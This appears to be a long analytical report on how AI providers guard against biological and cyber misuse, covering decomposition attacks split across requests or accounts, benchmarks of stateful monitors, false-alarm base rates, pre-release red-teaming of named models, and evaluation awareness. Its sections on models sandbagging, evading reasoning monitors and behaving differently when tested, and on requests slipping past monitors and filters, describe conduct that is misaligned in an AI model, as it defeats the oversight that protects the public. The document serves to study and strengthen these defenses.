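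*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. In the simplest case, each agent has one of two capabilities, and a forbidden capability requires both. A company that checks its agents separately therefore has no guarantee that the group is safe. Spera, who works for a company and has filed a provisional patent on a related method of checking, acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. The proof shows that such a combination is possible, but not how often it would occur among real agents.

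When a job is divided among agents, the best place to look for its goal may be the records of the whole group. If one provider runs all the agents, it can in principle combine those records and judge the job as a whole. If the work is spread across separate sessions, the provider must first work out which ones belong together. If it is spread across several providers, each has only its own part of the records unless they share information.

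## Tests of monitors that look across requests

A stateful monitor can in principle stop a decomposition attack if it sees all the requests together. Measuring how often one does so in practice requires test questions that guarded models refuse to answer outright, because otherwise nobody has a reason to split them up. Attackers must also need a guarded model to answer the questions, because otherwise catching the attempt prevents nothing.

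### What makes a useful test question

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, turned this reasoning into three criteria. (The paper first appeared as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*.) A question qualifies if:

- weak models without safeguards do no better on it than guessing,
- strong models with safeguards refuse it, and
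- strong models that are willing to answer it get it right.

Without the last criterion, a low score could simply mean that the question was impossible.

The team calls its method Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. It started from WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. WMDP's questions fail the second criterion because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9 per cent of them without refusing. The researchers therefore had a language model write harder and more openly harmful questions on the same topics. Several strong models agreed on an answer to 4,042 of the 4,800 candidates, and guarded models refused 1,227 of those. Only 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions were also too hard for the weak models.

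Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 refused over 90 per cent of the final biology questions, even though the questions were multiple-choice. That format therefore does not always suppress refusals, although it did in the two small models that Epifantsev and colleagues tested.

Brown and colleagues measure uplift by subtraction:

*uplift* = share answered correctly with the strong model's help − share the weak model answers correctly alone

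Suppose a weak model gets 12 of the 50 questions right by itself, and 30 right when it can also send requests to a strong model. The uplift is 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36. The subtraction matters because a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. When the researchers split the questions into harmless-looking requests, every guarded model they tested provided some uplift.

With only fifty questions, a score of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The answer key comes from agreement between models, so an error they all shared would count as the right answer. It is somewhat reassuring that ten other models' scores on the new questions closely followed their general ability in biology, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions. But choosing the right option on a test is very different from doing laboratory work.

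The first criterion also goes out of date. The weak models were Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, and an attacker in late 2026 could download a much better one. The attacker may no longer need a guarded model's help to answer some of the 50 questions, in which case the uplift on those questions has disappeared even though no safeguard has improved.

### Judging the user instead of the prompt

The detection results use a measure called AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two harmful cases score 9 and 5, and three harmless ones score 6, 3 and 2, the harmful case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUC of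 1.

Brown and colleagues first tested whether a monitor that read one prompt at a time could tell pieces of the harmful questions from pieces of ordinary WMDP questions, which guarded models answer. Llama Guard 3, an off-the-shelf safety classifier, had an AUC of 0.60, not much better than guessing. Training it on a fifth of the prompts raised the AUC to 0.76.

The stateful version scores every prompt with the classifier and keeps a list of the 30 most suspicious prompts from each user's whole history. In the test, these histories ran from 10 to 400 prompts. A language model then reads the list and decides whether the user is misusing the service. If it flags the user, the system denies all of that user's later requests.

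When a larger model, Llama 3 70B, read the list, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. When the small trained classifier read it, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. This suggests that a memory is of limited use unless the model reading it can work out what the entries have in common. Even the version with the larger model was far from secure, and the paper concludes that split requests can still often get past such monitors.

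Each simulated user was a random set of prompts from a pool, so the result is hard to apply to real people. A real scientist asks connected questions about one project, which may look more like a plan than a random set of harmless prompts does. This probably makes the test overstate how well the monitor would work in practice. But the harmless prompts all came from a test of hazardous knowledge, a subject most real users never go near, which probably has the opposite effect. The results don't show which effect is larger.

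### DecomposedHarm and its sequential monitor

The other main dataset, *DecomposedHarm* (2025), by Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues, covers harmful tasks in general, not biology specifically. It adapts tasks from Andriushchenko and colleagues' *AgentHarm*. According to Pramod and colleagues, who built on it, the part of the dataset written for agents contains 582 harmful series of requests and 583 harmless ones. The harmful series have three to 13 requests, with a median of seven. People checked how the goals had been split. Each series has a label marking the request at which the harmful goal becomes achievable.

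Chen and colleagues proposed a sequential monitor to go with it. After each request, a language model reads all the requests so far and estimates the probability that they serve a harmful purpose. The monitor halts the conversation when the estimate passes a set threshold. Among the ten models tested, a small model given worked examples or allowed to reason did better than larger reasoning models and cost much less to run. The lower cost matters because the monitor runs after every request.

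The scoring rule counts a detection as successful if it comes at or before the labelled request. A monitor that flags the first request in a harmful series therefore gets full marks, even if that request contained no evidence of a harmful plan. The rule penalises false alarms on the harmless series, so a monitor can't score well by flagging every series. But the score can't distinguish a monitor that recognised a plan from one that reacted only to the wording of the first request.

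### When should the alarm sound?

In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues published a benchmark that scores timing more strictly. They tested 17 monitor set-ups on its roughly 6,200 agent transcripts. The harmful transcripts cover decomposition and prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in an email or web page that the agent will read. Again, the harms are general, such as password theft.

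A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls within the "harm window". The window opens when the agent first commits itself to doing something harmful and closes with the action that carries out the overall goal. Suppose an office has banned surprise parties, and someone there is using an agent to organise one:

| Step | What the agent does | A first flag here counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up a colleague's birthday | Early |
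| 2 | Compares the prices of cakes | Early |
| 3 | Books a room under a false name, the first forbidden act | In the window |
| 4 | Orders the cake | In the window |
| 5 | Sends the invitations, so the party is on | In the window |
| 6 | Files the receipts | Late |

Only the first flag counts, so a monitor that objects at step 2 and again at step 4 scores as early.

Overall detection was strong. Gemma 4, an open-weight model, had an AUC of 0.95 on decomposition when it monitored by reading the whole conversation and judging the agent's latest action. It flagged 94 per cent of harmful transcripts while raising false alarms on no more than a tenth of harmless ones. When it saw only the agent's current message, its AUC was 0.90 and it flagged 78 per cent. Reading the whole conversation improved the AUC for all nine models tested both ways.

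The 0.90 is surprisingly high for a monitor with no memory, because decomposition is supposed to hide the goal from anyone who sees only one step. The score is probably high because the agents in these transcripts often did something plainly harmful well before the last request. The formal definition of decomposition allows such transcripts, but they make many of the benchmark's cases easier to catch than the ones that worry theorists.

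Timing was much worse. The best set-up for each model put its first flag inside the window for 50 per cent of the harmful decompositions with Gemma 4 and 54 per cent with Qwen3.6. For those figures, the researchers chose the most favourable alarm threshold after seeing the results. When they fixed the threshold beforehand on separate transcripts, as a company would have to, the best results fell to 38 and 40 per cent. Nearly all the badly timed flags were early.

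It is debatable how much an early flag matters. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message that the agent had not yet sent. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, because the label marked the start of harm slightly too late. Only one was a mistake. A company worried about weapons would presumably rather hear about preparation than wait for the first harmful act, and the set-ups stayed at or near the same limit on false alarms however early they flagged. The low timing scores therefore show that these monitors are bad at identifying when harm begins, which is a less serious failing than not detecting it.

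The harm window also fits biology poorly. An agent can steal a password within the transcript, so the window closes at a visible action. A biological weapon would need laboratory work that would not appear in the transcript, and the last thing a monitor could see might be an ordinary-looking answer. A test of timing in biology would need a different end point, such as the answer that supplies the last piece of information someone needs.

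The benchmark also includes copies of harmful transcripts, changed so that the agent refuses at the point where it would first have done something harmful. Set-ups that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 per cent of these copies on most models. A set-up that judged the purpose of the whole conversation flagged over 80 per cent on nearly every model, and often treated the refusal itself as a sign of danger.

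Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the agent did no harm. That makes sense for a system that blocks actions, since there was nothing left to block. But it seems wrong for a system that monitors accounts, because the provider might well want to know about a person whose harmful request has just failed.

All of these numbers come from artificial settings. Gemma 4 wrote every agent message and tool result in the decomposition transcripts, and language models also chose the message at which each window opens. Two models labelled 40 transcripts separately and chose exactly the same message in 67.5 per cent of them. The transcripts are also fixed, so the results give little evidence of how the monitor would perform against someone who adapts to it.

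### From one conversation to many accounts

Each of those transcripts is a single conversation, the easiest case because all the evidence is in one place. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested monitors on attacks where the evidence is spread across sessions. The scenarios involve workplace agents that handle customer records, software and money. A monitor that judged each session separately caught roughly half as many attacks when the harm was visible only across sessions.

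A monitor that read every message from every session in one long log also lost about half its detections. The log fitted easily within the model's input limit, so the monitor missed evidence it had been given. Only a monitor that kept a list of the 50 most telling messages avoided a similar loss. This agrees with the biology test, where a short list of suspicious prompts also helped. But the benchmark is small, with 54 scenarios in each of its two sets. It used only Claude models as judges, and its one author works for a security company.

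*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, which shares some authors with the biology benchmark, describes a system that also links requests from different accounts. A first monitor scores every request for suspicion. Each request is then grouped with similar ones from other users, and if a group's combined suspicion is high enough, a language model reads the related transcripts together. About 99 per cent of requests are hardly delayed, because they never reach this last stage.

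The researchers hid cybersecurity attacks among harmless traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the linking monitor caught 81 to 87 per cent of the attacks and interrupted 2.4 to 3.1 per cent of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75 per cent while interrupting a similar share. When the ratio was a hundred to one, the linking monitor caught 66 per cent of the attacks and the ordinary monitor caught 55 per cent. Each interrupted 1.5 per cent of harmless conversations, or about 400 in a stream of 27,200.

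Only the 50-question test covers biology, and none of these evaluations covers chemical weapons. Finding attackers by grouping similar requests may well be harder in biology than in cybersecurity. The harmless requests in the cybersecurity test were ordinary programming and web tasks, which differ a good deal from breaking into a computer. In biology, a group of similar questions about one dangerous microbe could come from an attacker with several accounts or from students in a university course.

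### Ten misusers among a million accounts

Benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does. Half of the agent tasks in *DecomposedHarm* are harmful, and even one harmful task for every hundred harmless ones would be a high rate for a public service. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, ten of which belong to people trying to misuse the service. Suppose also that its monitor detects 95 per cent of those people and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, which would be very good by the standards of this research.

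| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Other users | 10,000 | 989,990 | 999,990 |

The monitor raises about ten true alerts and ten thousand false ones, so roughly one flagged account in 1,050 belongs to a misuser. Better detection hardly helps, because catching every misuser would add only half a true alert on average. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would remove 9,000 false alerts. For half of the alerts to be true, the monitor could flag only about one innocent user in 100,000.

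A monitor's AUC doesn't depend on how common misuse is, so it doesn't show how many of the monitor's alerts will be false when misuse is rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) show this for prompt-injection detectors in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. One detector had a respectable AUC of 0.879, but it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one if 2 per cent of sessions were attacks, and about 250 if 0.1 per cent were. They also audited eleven evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

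The detector also flagged 12 per cent of ordinary harmless sessions but 39 per cent of harmless sessions designed to look suspicious. In biology, scientists who study pathogens and toxins are the people whose harmless work looks suspicious. A detector's false-alarm rate could therefore be 1 per cent across all users but much higher among these scientists.

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is a generous assumption. Pramod and colleagues allowed 10 per cent, and the rates in the cybersecurity test across accounts were between about 1.5 and 4 per cent. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tests a small program that reads a model's internal numbers while it works. With the alarm threshold set to allow 5 per cent false alarms, the program caught 93 per cent of the harmful excerpts in the test. These rates also apply to single conversations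 or transcripts, and a regular user has many of them. Even at 1 per cent, someone with 100 harmless conversations would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. Real errors probably cluster on the same people, so fewer users would be wrongly flagged, but those users would be flagged more often.

### Review, blocking and privacy

If the odds that a flagged user is dangerous are one in 1,050, a provider can't reasonably close every flagged account, because that would shut out ten thousand people to stop about ten. Someone might still defend that trade for a threat as grave as a biological weapon, but the ten thousand would include many of the people who develop vaccines and treatments, and losing their work would also lead to deaths.

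Human review is more practical. If an expert needed 15 minutes for each flagged account, 10,000 alerts would take about 2,500 hours, or one to two years of work for one person, which a large company could afford. A service with a hundred times as many accounts and the same false-alarm rate would need a hundred times as many experts. Few people can judge whether a series of biology questions is innocent.

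A second automatic check before the human one would reduce the number of alerts that people have to review. If it also kept 95 per cent of the true alerts and 1 per cent of the false ones, it would leave nine true alerts and a hundred false ones, which one reviewer could read in a few days. The real number of false alerts would be higher, because this calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, and a toxicologist whose questions trigger the first is quite likely to trigger the second. The provider could also respond to an early alert with a milder measure than a ban, such as asking the user to verify their identity, or giving only general answers on the topic until someone has reviewed the account.

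Review intrudes on users' privacy even when it ends well for them. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". In the example, a reviewer would read the conversations of ten thousand innocent people, some of whom will have written about unpublished research or their own illnesses. Linking accounts intrudes further, because the system has to compare strangers' conversations and may show several of them to the same language model.

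A stateful monitor must also keep records, and it can only connect requests that are still on record. OpenAI expects an attacker to return over weeks or months. A provider that deleted its records after a week would better protect its users' privacy, but its monitor could never analyze most of such an attacker's requests together.

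## Assessments before release by developers and outside experts

Researchers tested most of those monitors on invented conversations. Shortly before a release, developers and a few outside organisations can test the real product, including the safeguards customers will encounter. They can also switch off one layer of protection, which customers can't do, to see how well the others work without it.

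### Who gets access, and to what

Developers run most of the tests themselves and invite outsiders to run others. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI brought in SecureBio and four private companies that specialise in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The four companies used a special connection that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI's own red-teamers could also read the company's internal safeguard policies and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This extra access partly makes up for the testers' lack of time, since an outside attacker has none of this information but may have months to spare.

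SecureBio receives several variants of the same model. It measures ability with a variant that has its safeguards turned off, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. Another variant keeps the model's own refusals but runs without the provider's biological filters, so any refusal must come from the model. The others have the full protections of the public product.

SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with written tests of biological knowledge, tasks for agents and the BioTIER refusal questions. Its virologists also put high-risk questions to variants of the model by hand. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

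Testers have little time to assess a model. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026, with the biological filters off throughout. It got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

### A fault that the filters hid

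Earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request in one of SecureBio's agentic biosecurity tests with the filters off. The first filters-off variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1 per cent of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them.

| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Model's own refusals | Provider's filters | Requests refused |
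|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards-off | Removed | Off | 0% |
| Filters off, first version | Present | Off | 2.1% |
| Filters off, updated version | Present | Off | 100% |
| Three versions with production safeguards | Present | On | 100%, by provider blocks |

The versions with production safeguards refused every request throughout the assessment. Someone who tested only the finished product would have recorded a refusal rate of 100 per cent before and after the repair, with no reason to suspect that the model itself had at first refused almost nothing. Benchmarks such as BioTIER and RefusalBench could not have revealed the fault either, because they count a provider block as a refusal.

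SecureBio gives two reasons to repair a layer even when another one catches everything. A jailbreak could get past the filters, and a provider could switch them off for trusted customers. OpenAI says its access programme keeps the most dangerous categories blocked even for vetted biologists. If that is right, the second reason is weaker.

The jailbreak argument is stronger. Suppose an attacker gets one request in ten past the filter. The early variant would have refused hardly any of those, so it would have helped with about 98 of every 1,000 requests sent. A model that refused 99 per cent of the requests that reached it would have helped with about one. This holds only if the trick that gets past the filter does not also get past the model's refusals.

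In some partial failures, the early variant replaced the dangerous element of a request with something harmless and continued to help. SecureBio accepts that this can reduce the direct risk but notes that a user might apply the same help to something harmful. A grader who checked only whether the output contained anything dangerous could have marked these runs as safe.

SecureBio repeated the same test after the fix, so the perfect score does not show whether OpenAI restored the model's caution in general or only for this kind of request. If a model refuses all of 50 independent requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Even so, outside testers found a serious gap within four days of getting access, and OpenAI fixed it, at least on this test, before the public could use the model.

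### How OpenAI reports its safeguards

Developers publish most of their own results in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day of the release. According to a summary in the blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol had become easier to jailbreak during development, and that it had adjusted which high-risk requests both models refuse. This adjustment may or may not be the repair that followed SecureBio's warning.

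According to the September card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model without the filters, using prompts written by automated attackers. GPT-6 Astra withstood 98.2 per cent of the prompts that sought the most severe kind of biological help, compared with 10.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison overstates the newer model's advantage, because OpenAI had told the attackers to write prompts that defeated its earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had played no part in the model's training, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to recognise one attacker's style. Two cheaper models in the same family scored between 73 and 82 per cent.

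Because a real attacker can keep trying, OpenAI also uses attackers that adjust their approach during a conversation, and it counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. Under this much stricter standard, a model with a 98.2 per cent chance of withstanding each attempt would have only about a 40 per cent chance of withstanding 50 independent attempts (0.982⁵⁰). The test leaves out the public product's filters and account bans, which would make repeated attempts harder.

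OpenAI has also added a filter that monitors the numbers a model computes internally as it writes an answer. If their pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer until a second check determines whether the content is harmful. These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain and retune the filter for each one. A good result on an earlier model is therefore weak evidence about a new model's filter.

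One part of the automated red-teaming of GPT-6 Astra, covering both biology and cybersecurity, used as much computing power as a single A100 graphics processor running for about 23 years. The four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. Those criteria include how much forbidden content a jailbreak opens up and how much it damages the model's abilities, so the companies may have found smaller weaknesses. OpenAI expects any model of this type to have some jailbreaks that work across many forbidden requests, and it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

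Two figures in the same card show that results depend heavily on who writes the questions. On OpenAI's severe biology prompts, 99.8 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's answers were safe, even without filters. With safeguards on, the model refused 82.9 per cent of the BioTIER requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse. Judging by OpenAI's prompts, about one dangerous request in 500 would get an answer, compared with about one in six judging by BioTIER. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a BioTIER refusal rate of 66 per cent for that earlier model.

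Both figures can be accurate, because SecureBio's hazardous set includes a dual-use tier and OpenAI permits some of the answers that SecureBio would withhold from the general public. The disagreement is mainly about policy, and it would have been hidden if OpenAI had published only its own score instead of both. Neither figure measures how harmful the answered requests were, and SecureBio had noted in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that the answers varied a good deal in risk.

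### Fable 5's biology filters

Anthropic took a blunter approach with its most capable models. It releases the same underlying model as Claude Fable, which is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and as Claude Mythos, which is limited to vetted users and has looser ones. When Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, its filters blocked almost all questions about biology and sent them to a less capable model, at the time Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but that figure covers every subject, and most people never ask about biology.

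Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company blocked nearly all biology requests. Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon, and its filters could not yet reliably separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Improving the filters first would have delayed the release by weeks or months, while the block let everyone else use the model in the meantime. Anthropic expected the policy to frustrate biologists but accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic.

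Its example shows why it is hard to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones more precisely. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. A filter that blocked every request to isolate a toxic substance would also have blocked that work.

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the filter with a narrower one. It rewrote the rules for what the filter blocks, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then used the rules to produce new training examples and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests, about 85 per cent fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Patients can now ask Fable 5 about their laboratory results, and students can ask it about cells. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model,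 so Anthropic says that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biological research or drug development.

The 85 per cent reduction in diverted requests makes the system more convenient to use, but by itself it is not evidence about safety. Suppose the old filter diverted 1,000 requests, of which 990 were harmless and ten were dangerous. The new one would divert 150, which might include all ten of the dangerous requests or none of them. Anthropic says it verified that the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it gives no rate. Without one, an outsider cannot tell whether the filter became more accurate or merely more lenient.

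Diverting a request to a second model is less disruptive for the user than refusing it, because the user still gets an answer. But diverting is safe only if the second model is safe, and that model has become more capable. By August it was Opus 5, which Anthropic treats as having CB-1 capabilities, enough to help beginners make known weapons. Anthropic argues that Opus 5 could not help an attacker as much as Fable 5 could, because it has less biological ability. Opus 5 also has its own safeguards.

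Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, again with strong safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs biomedical researchers to a verification programme where they can apply to use Mythos. The company may again have started cautiously with Opus 5.5, whose filters also loosened that autumn.

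### The judgement on Mythos 5.1

How strict the filters need to be depends on what the model can do. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model has CB-1 capabilities but does not reach CB-2, the level at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

Outside reviewers who read the published evidence agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but they thought the evidence was somewhat limited. Most of it came from specialists who worked with the model and gave their opinion of its advice. The reviewers suspected there were fewer than ten of these specialists, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If two of those three had unusually high or low standards, the finding on chemistry could change.

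The reviewers also doubted whether one automated test had shown the model's full ability. They estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources and that the model might have scored higher with more. They noted that Anthropic had added no automated test for this threshold since May. As models improve, assessments that need many hours of experts' time become harder to finish before a release.

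The reviewers' strongest complaint was that Anthropic had not reported any outside assessment of the chemical and biological evidence, although it had used outside testers in other areas. For example, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had examined the model's ability to speed up AI research. The reviewers' agreement with Anthropic does not replace such an assessment, because they could check whether its conclusion followed from what it had published, but not whether the unpublished results supported it.

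Very few people have the expertise that CB-2 describes, and showing the evidence to more of them would carry some risk. These are reasons for Anthropic to use a small panel, but one independent organisation could still read the confidential results and publish its conclusion. The reviewers propose this, and SecureBio has already done something similar for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

### Government tests and bug bounties

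Governments also test models before and after release. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests in which OpenAI models tried to break into a simulated company network with their cybersecurity safeguards disabled. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both broke into it, and it was the hardest network the institute had built so far. The institute warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on. The tests concern computer security, so they are no evidence about refusals in biology or chemistry.

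In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards. NeuronFeed reported that OpenAI launched one for biology alongside GPT-5.5. A bounty can attract more people, with more varied ideas, than a company could employ. A successful entry proves that a weakness exists, but a bounty that nobody wins is hard to interpret, because the safeguards may be strong or the prize may have been too small to attract the people who could have beaten them. A bounty also does not measure how often ordinary dangerous requests get through.

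### What short and private tests can miss

SecureBio noticed within four days that GPT-6.2 Astra had almost stopped refusing a certain kind of request. A gap that large shows up quickly, but rare failures take many more attempts to find. A few days is also too short to test whether account monitoring catches people who keep coming back, as it is meant to, and an 18-day assessment cannot reproduce months of patient probing.

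A pre-release result also describes only the version tested at the time, because the product keeps changing. SecureBio received updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra only a week before its final report was due, and the repeated BioTIER tests showed that filters continue to change after release.

Companies withhold some of what they find. The GPT-6 Astra card's account of safeguards summarizes an internal report, and OpenAI says the full version includes details that could help attackers. OpenAI also tests its safeguards against three detailed biological attack scenarios, which it has shown only to selected outsiders. Keeping dangerous details from attackers is a good reason for secrecy, but OpenAI also has a commercial interest in what it publishes, and readers cannot tell which of these considerations led to a particular omission.

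Outside testers depend on the developer for access, so they have some reason to stay on good terms with it. SecureBio nonetheless published an embarrassing number for GPT-6.2 Astra and called it the most consequential result of the assessment, which is evidence that this dependence does not always silence testers. But SecureBio published its summary on 2 December, 15 days after the release, so early customers could not read this independent view before using the model.

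System cards can also change after publication. On 9 September, six days after GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI expanded the discussion of limitations in the card's section on alignment, the model's tendency to act as its developers and users intend. It added that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI was writing about the model's own misbehaviour, but the point applies equally to refusals.

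### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave differently because it has noticed that someone is testing it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The model could refuse more often in a safety test than in ordinary use. In a test of dangerous abilities, it could give worse answers than it is able to, which is known as sandbagging. Either effect would make the model look safer than it is.

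Current models show signs of both. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model could underperform in tests without being detected. OpenAI had deliberately pushed the model to evade its monitors, so this shows an ability and isn't evidence that the model does so unprompted. Mowshowitz, citing OpenAI's card, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He worries that sandbagging could have affected the biology scores, though he treats this as part of a general concern and doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

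A simple calculation shows how much this could distort a refusal score. Let *f* be the share of dangerous requests that a model answers in a test, and *a* the share of cases in which it recognises the test. In the worst case, the model refuses every request it recognises as a test, so all its failures come from the others. Its failure rate when it does not recognise a test is then

*f* ÷ (1 − *a*)

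If a model recognises half of the tests and its measured failure rate is 0.2 per cent, its true failure rate could be 0.4 per cent. If it recognises 99 per cent of them, the true rate could be 20 per cent. The calculation assumes that the requests it recognises are otherwise no different from the rest. Nobody knows what share of the tests a model recognises, because it may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

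It is also uncertain whether recognising a test makes models refuse. In earlier experiments, changing models' internal numbers to make them more or less aware of being tested also changed how they refused. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) investigated why, using open-weight models. In 12.6 to 51.8 per cent of runs on standard sets of harmful requests, depending on the model and the benchmark, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested.

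The researchers identified the neurons, or individual units of the network, whose activity differed most between passages that mentioned a test and the rest of the same reasoning. They then held 5,000 of these neurons at the average activity measured in passages that did not mention a test. Mentions of a test fell to at most 1.4 per cent of runs. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

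In QwQ-32B, the model Feng and colleagues examined most closely, refusals fell as well. They fell even in runs where the model had never mentioned a test, and its written remarks about tests accounted for only 4 to 10 per cent of the decrease. The chosen neurons contributed directly to the model's refusal direction, the internal pattern that separates refusing from complying. When the researchers left that contribution intact and suppressed the rest, the model still hardly ever mentioned a test, but about half of the lost refusals returned.

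The earlier experiments may therefore have overstated the effect of awareness, because changing these neurons also weakens refusal directly. A model that writes "this looks like a test" and then refuses might well have refused without writing it, so deleting such runs from a safety evaluation, or counting them as suspect, would not reliably correct the score. Awareness that the model doesn't put into words could still affect refusals, since the same intervention also lowered a measure of it.

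Feng and colleagues also followed a second model, OLMo 3, through its stages of training. It mentioned a test about equally often after the first two stages but substantially more often after the last, in which it learned by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Many leading reasoning models go through similar training. But both models in the study are small compared with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the benchmarks covered harmful requests in general, so the percentages may not apply to refusals about weapons.

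If models do behave better when they recognise a test, a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. The early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra helped with nearly every request in an assessment that it may well have recognised, so there is little reason to think it would have been more careful with a real user, unless it helped because it had concluded that the exercise was harmless. The updated variant's perfect score is open to more doubt, since a model that had learned to recognise this particular test could get the same score.

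## Capability tests and trials with people

The harm a failed refusal could do depends on whether the model's help is correct and whether the person asking could use it. Testers use written questions and agent tasks to check whether the help is correct. To check whether people could use it, they recruit participants, give only some of them a model, and compare the two groups' results. These trials come closest to measuring uplift, but Marshall and colleagues point out that they are too slow, expensive and ethically constrained to replace tests of the models themselves.

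### Questions that most virologists get wrong

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, consists of questions about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. Each question has four to ten statements, and the test-taker must pick all the true ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look up anything, but could not ask colleagues or use a language model. They got about 22 per cent of the questions right. GPT-6.2 Astra got about 61 per cent, according to SecureBio.

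The scoring widens the gap because one wrong judgment makes the whole question count as wrong. Suppose a question has six statements and mistakes are independent. Someone who judges each statement correctly 78 per cent of the time gets the whole question right about 23 per cent of the time (0.78⁶). A second test-taker who judges each statement correctly 92 per cent of the time gets it right 61 per cent of the time. That would still be a large difference in skill, since the second test-taker makes about a third as many mistakes.

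Gaps of a few points between models mean little. When Anthropic updated its software for running the test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, so Mythos 5 moved ahead of Opus 5. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over GPT-6 Astra is also about three points, and it scored lower than GPT-6 Astra on two of SecureBio's other knowledge tests.

SecureBio leaves refused questions out of these scores. If a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and correctly answers 24 of the other 40, its refusal-corrected score is 60 per cent, but a user who asked all 100 would get only 24 correct answers. The correction removes most of the effect of the safeguards. Four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with different levels of protection all scored between about 59 and 62 per cent. The 61 per cent score is therefore a guide to how many correct answers someone might get if the safeguards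 failed, and ordinary users could get far fewer.

The test also doesn't involve users. Specialists wrote the questions and included the details needed to answer them. A beginner with a failed experiment might not know which details to mention, and might not notice if the answer was wrong.

### What agents can do with biological software

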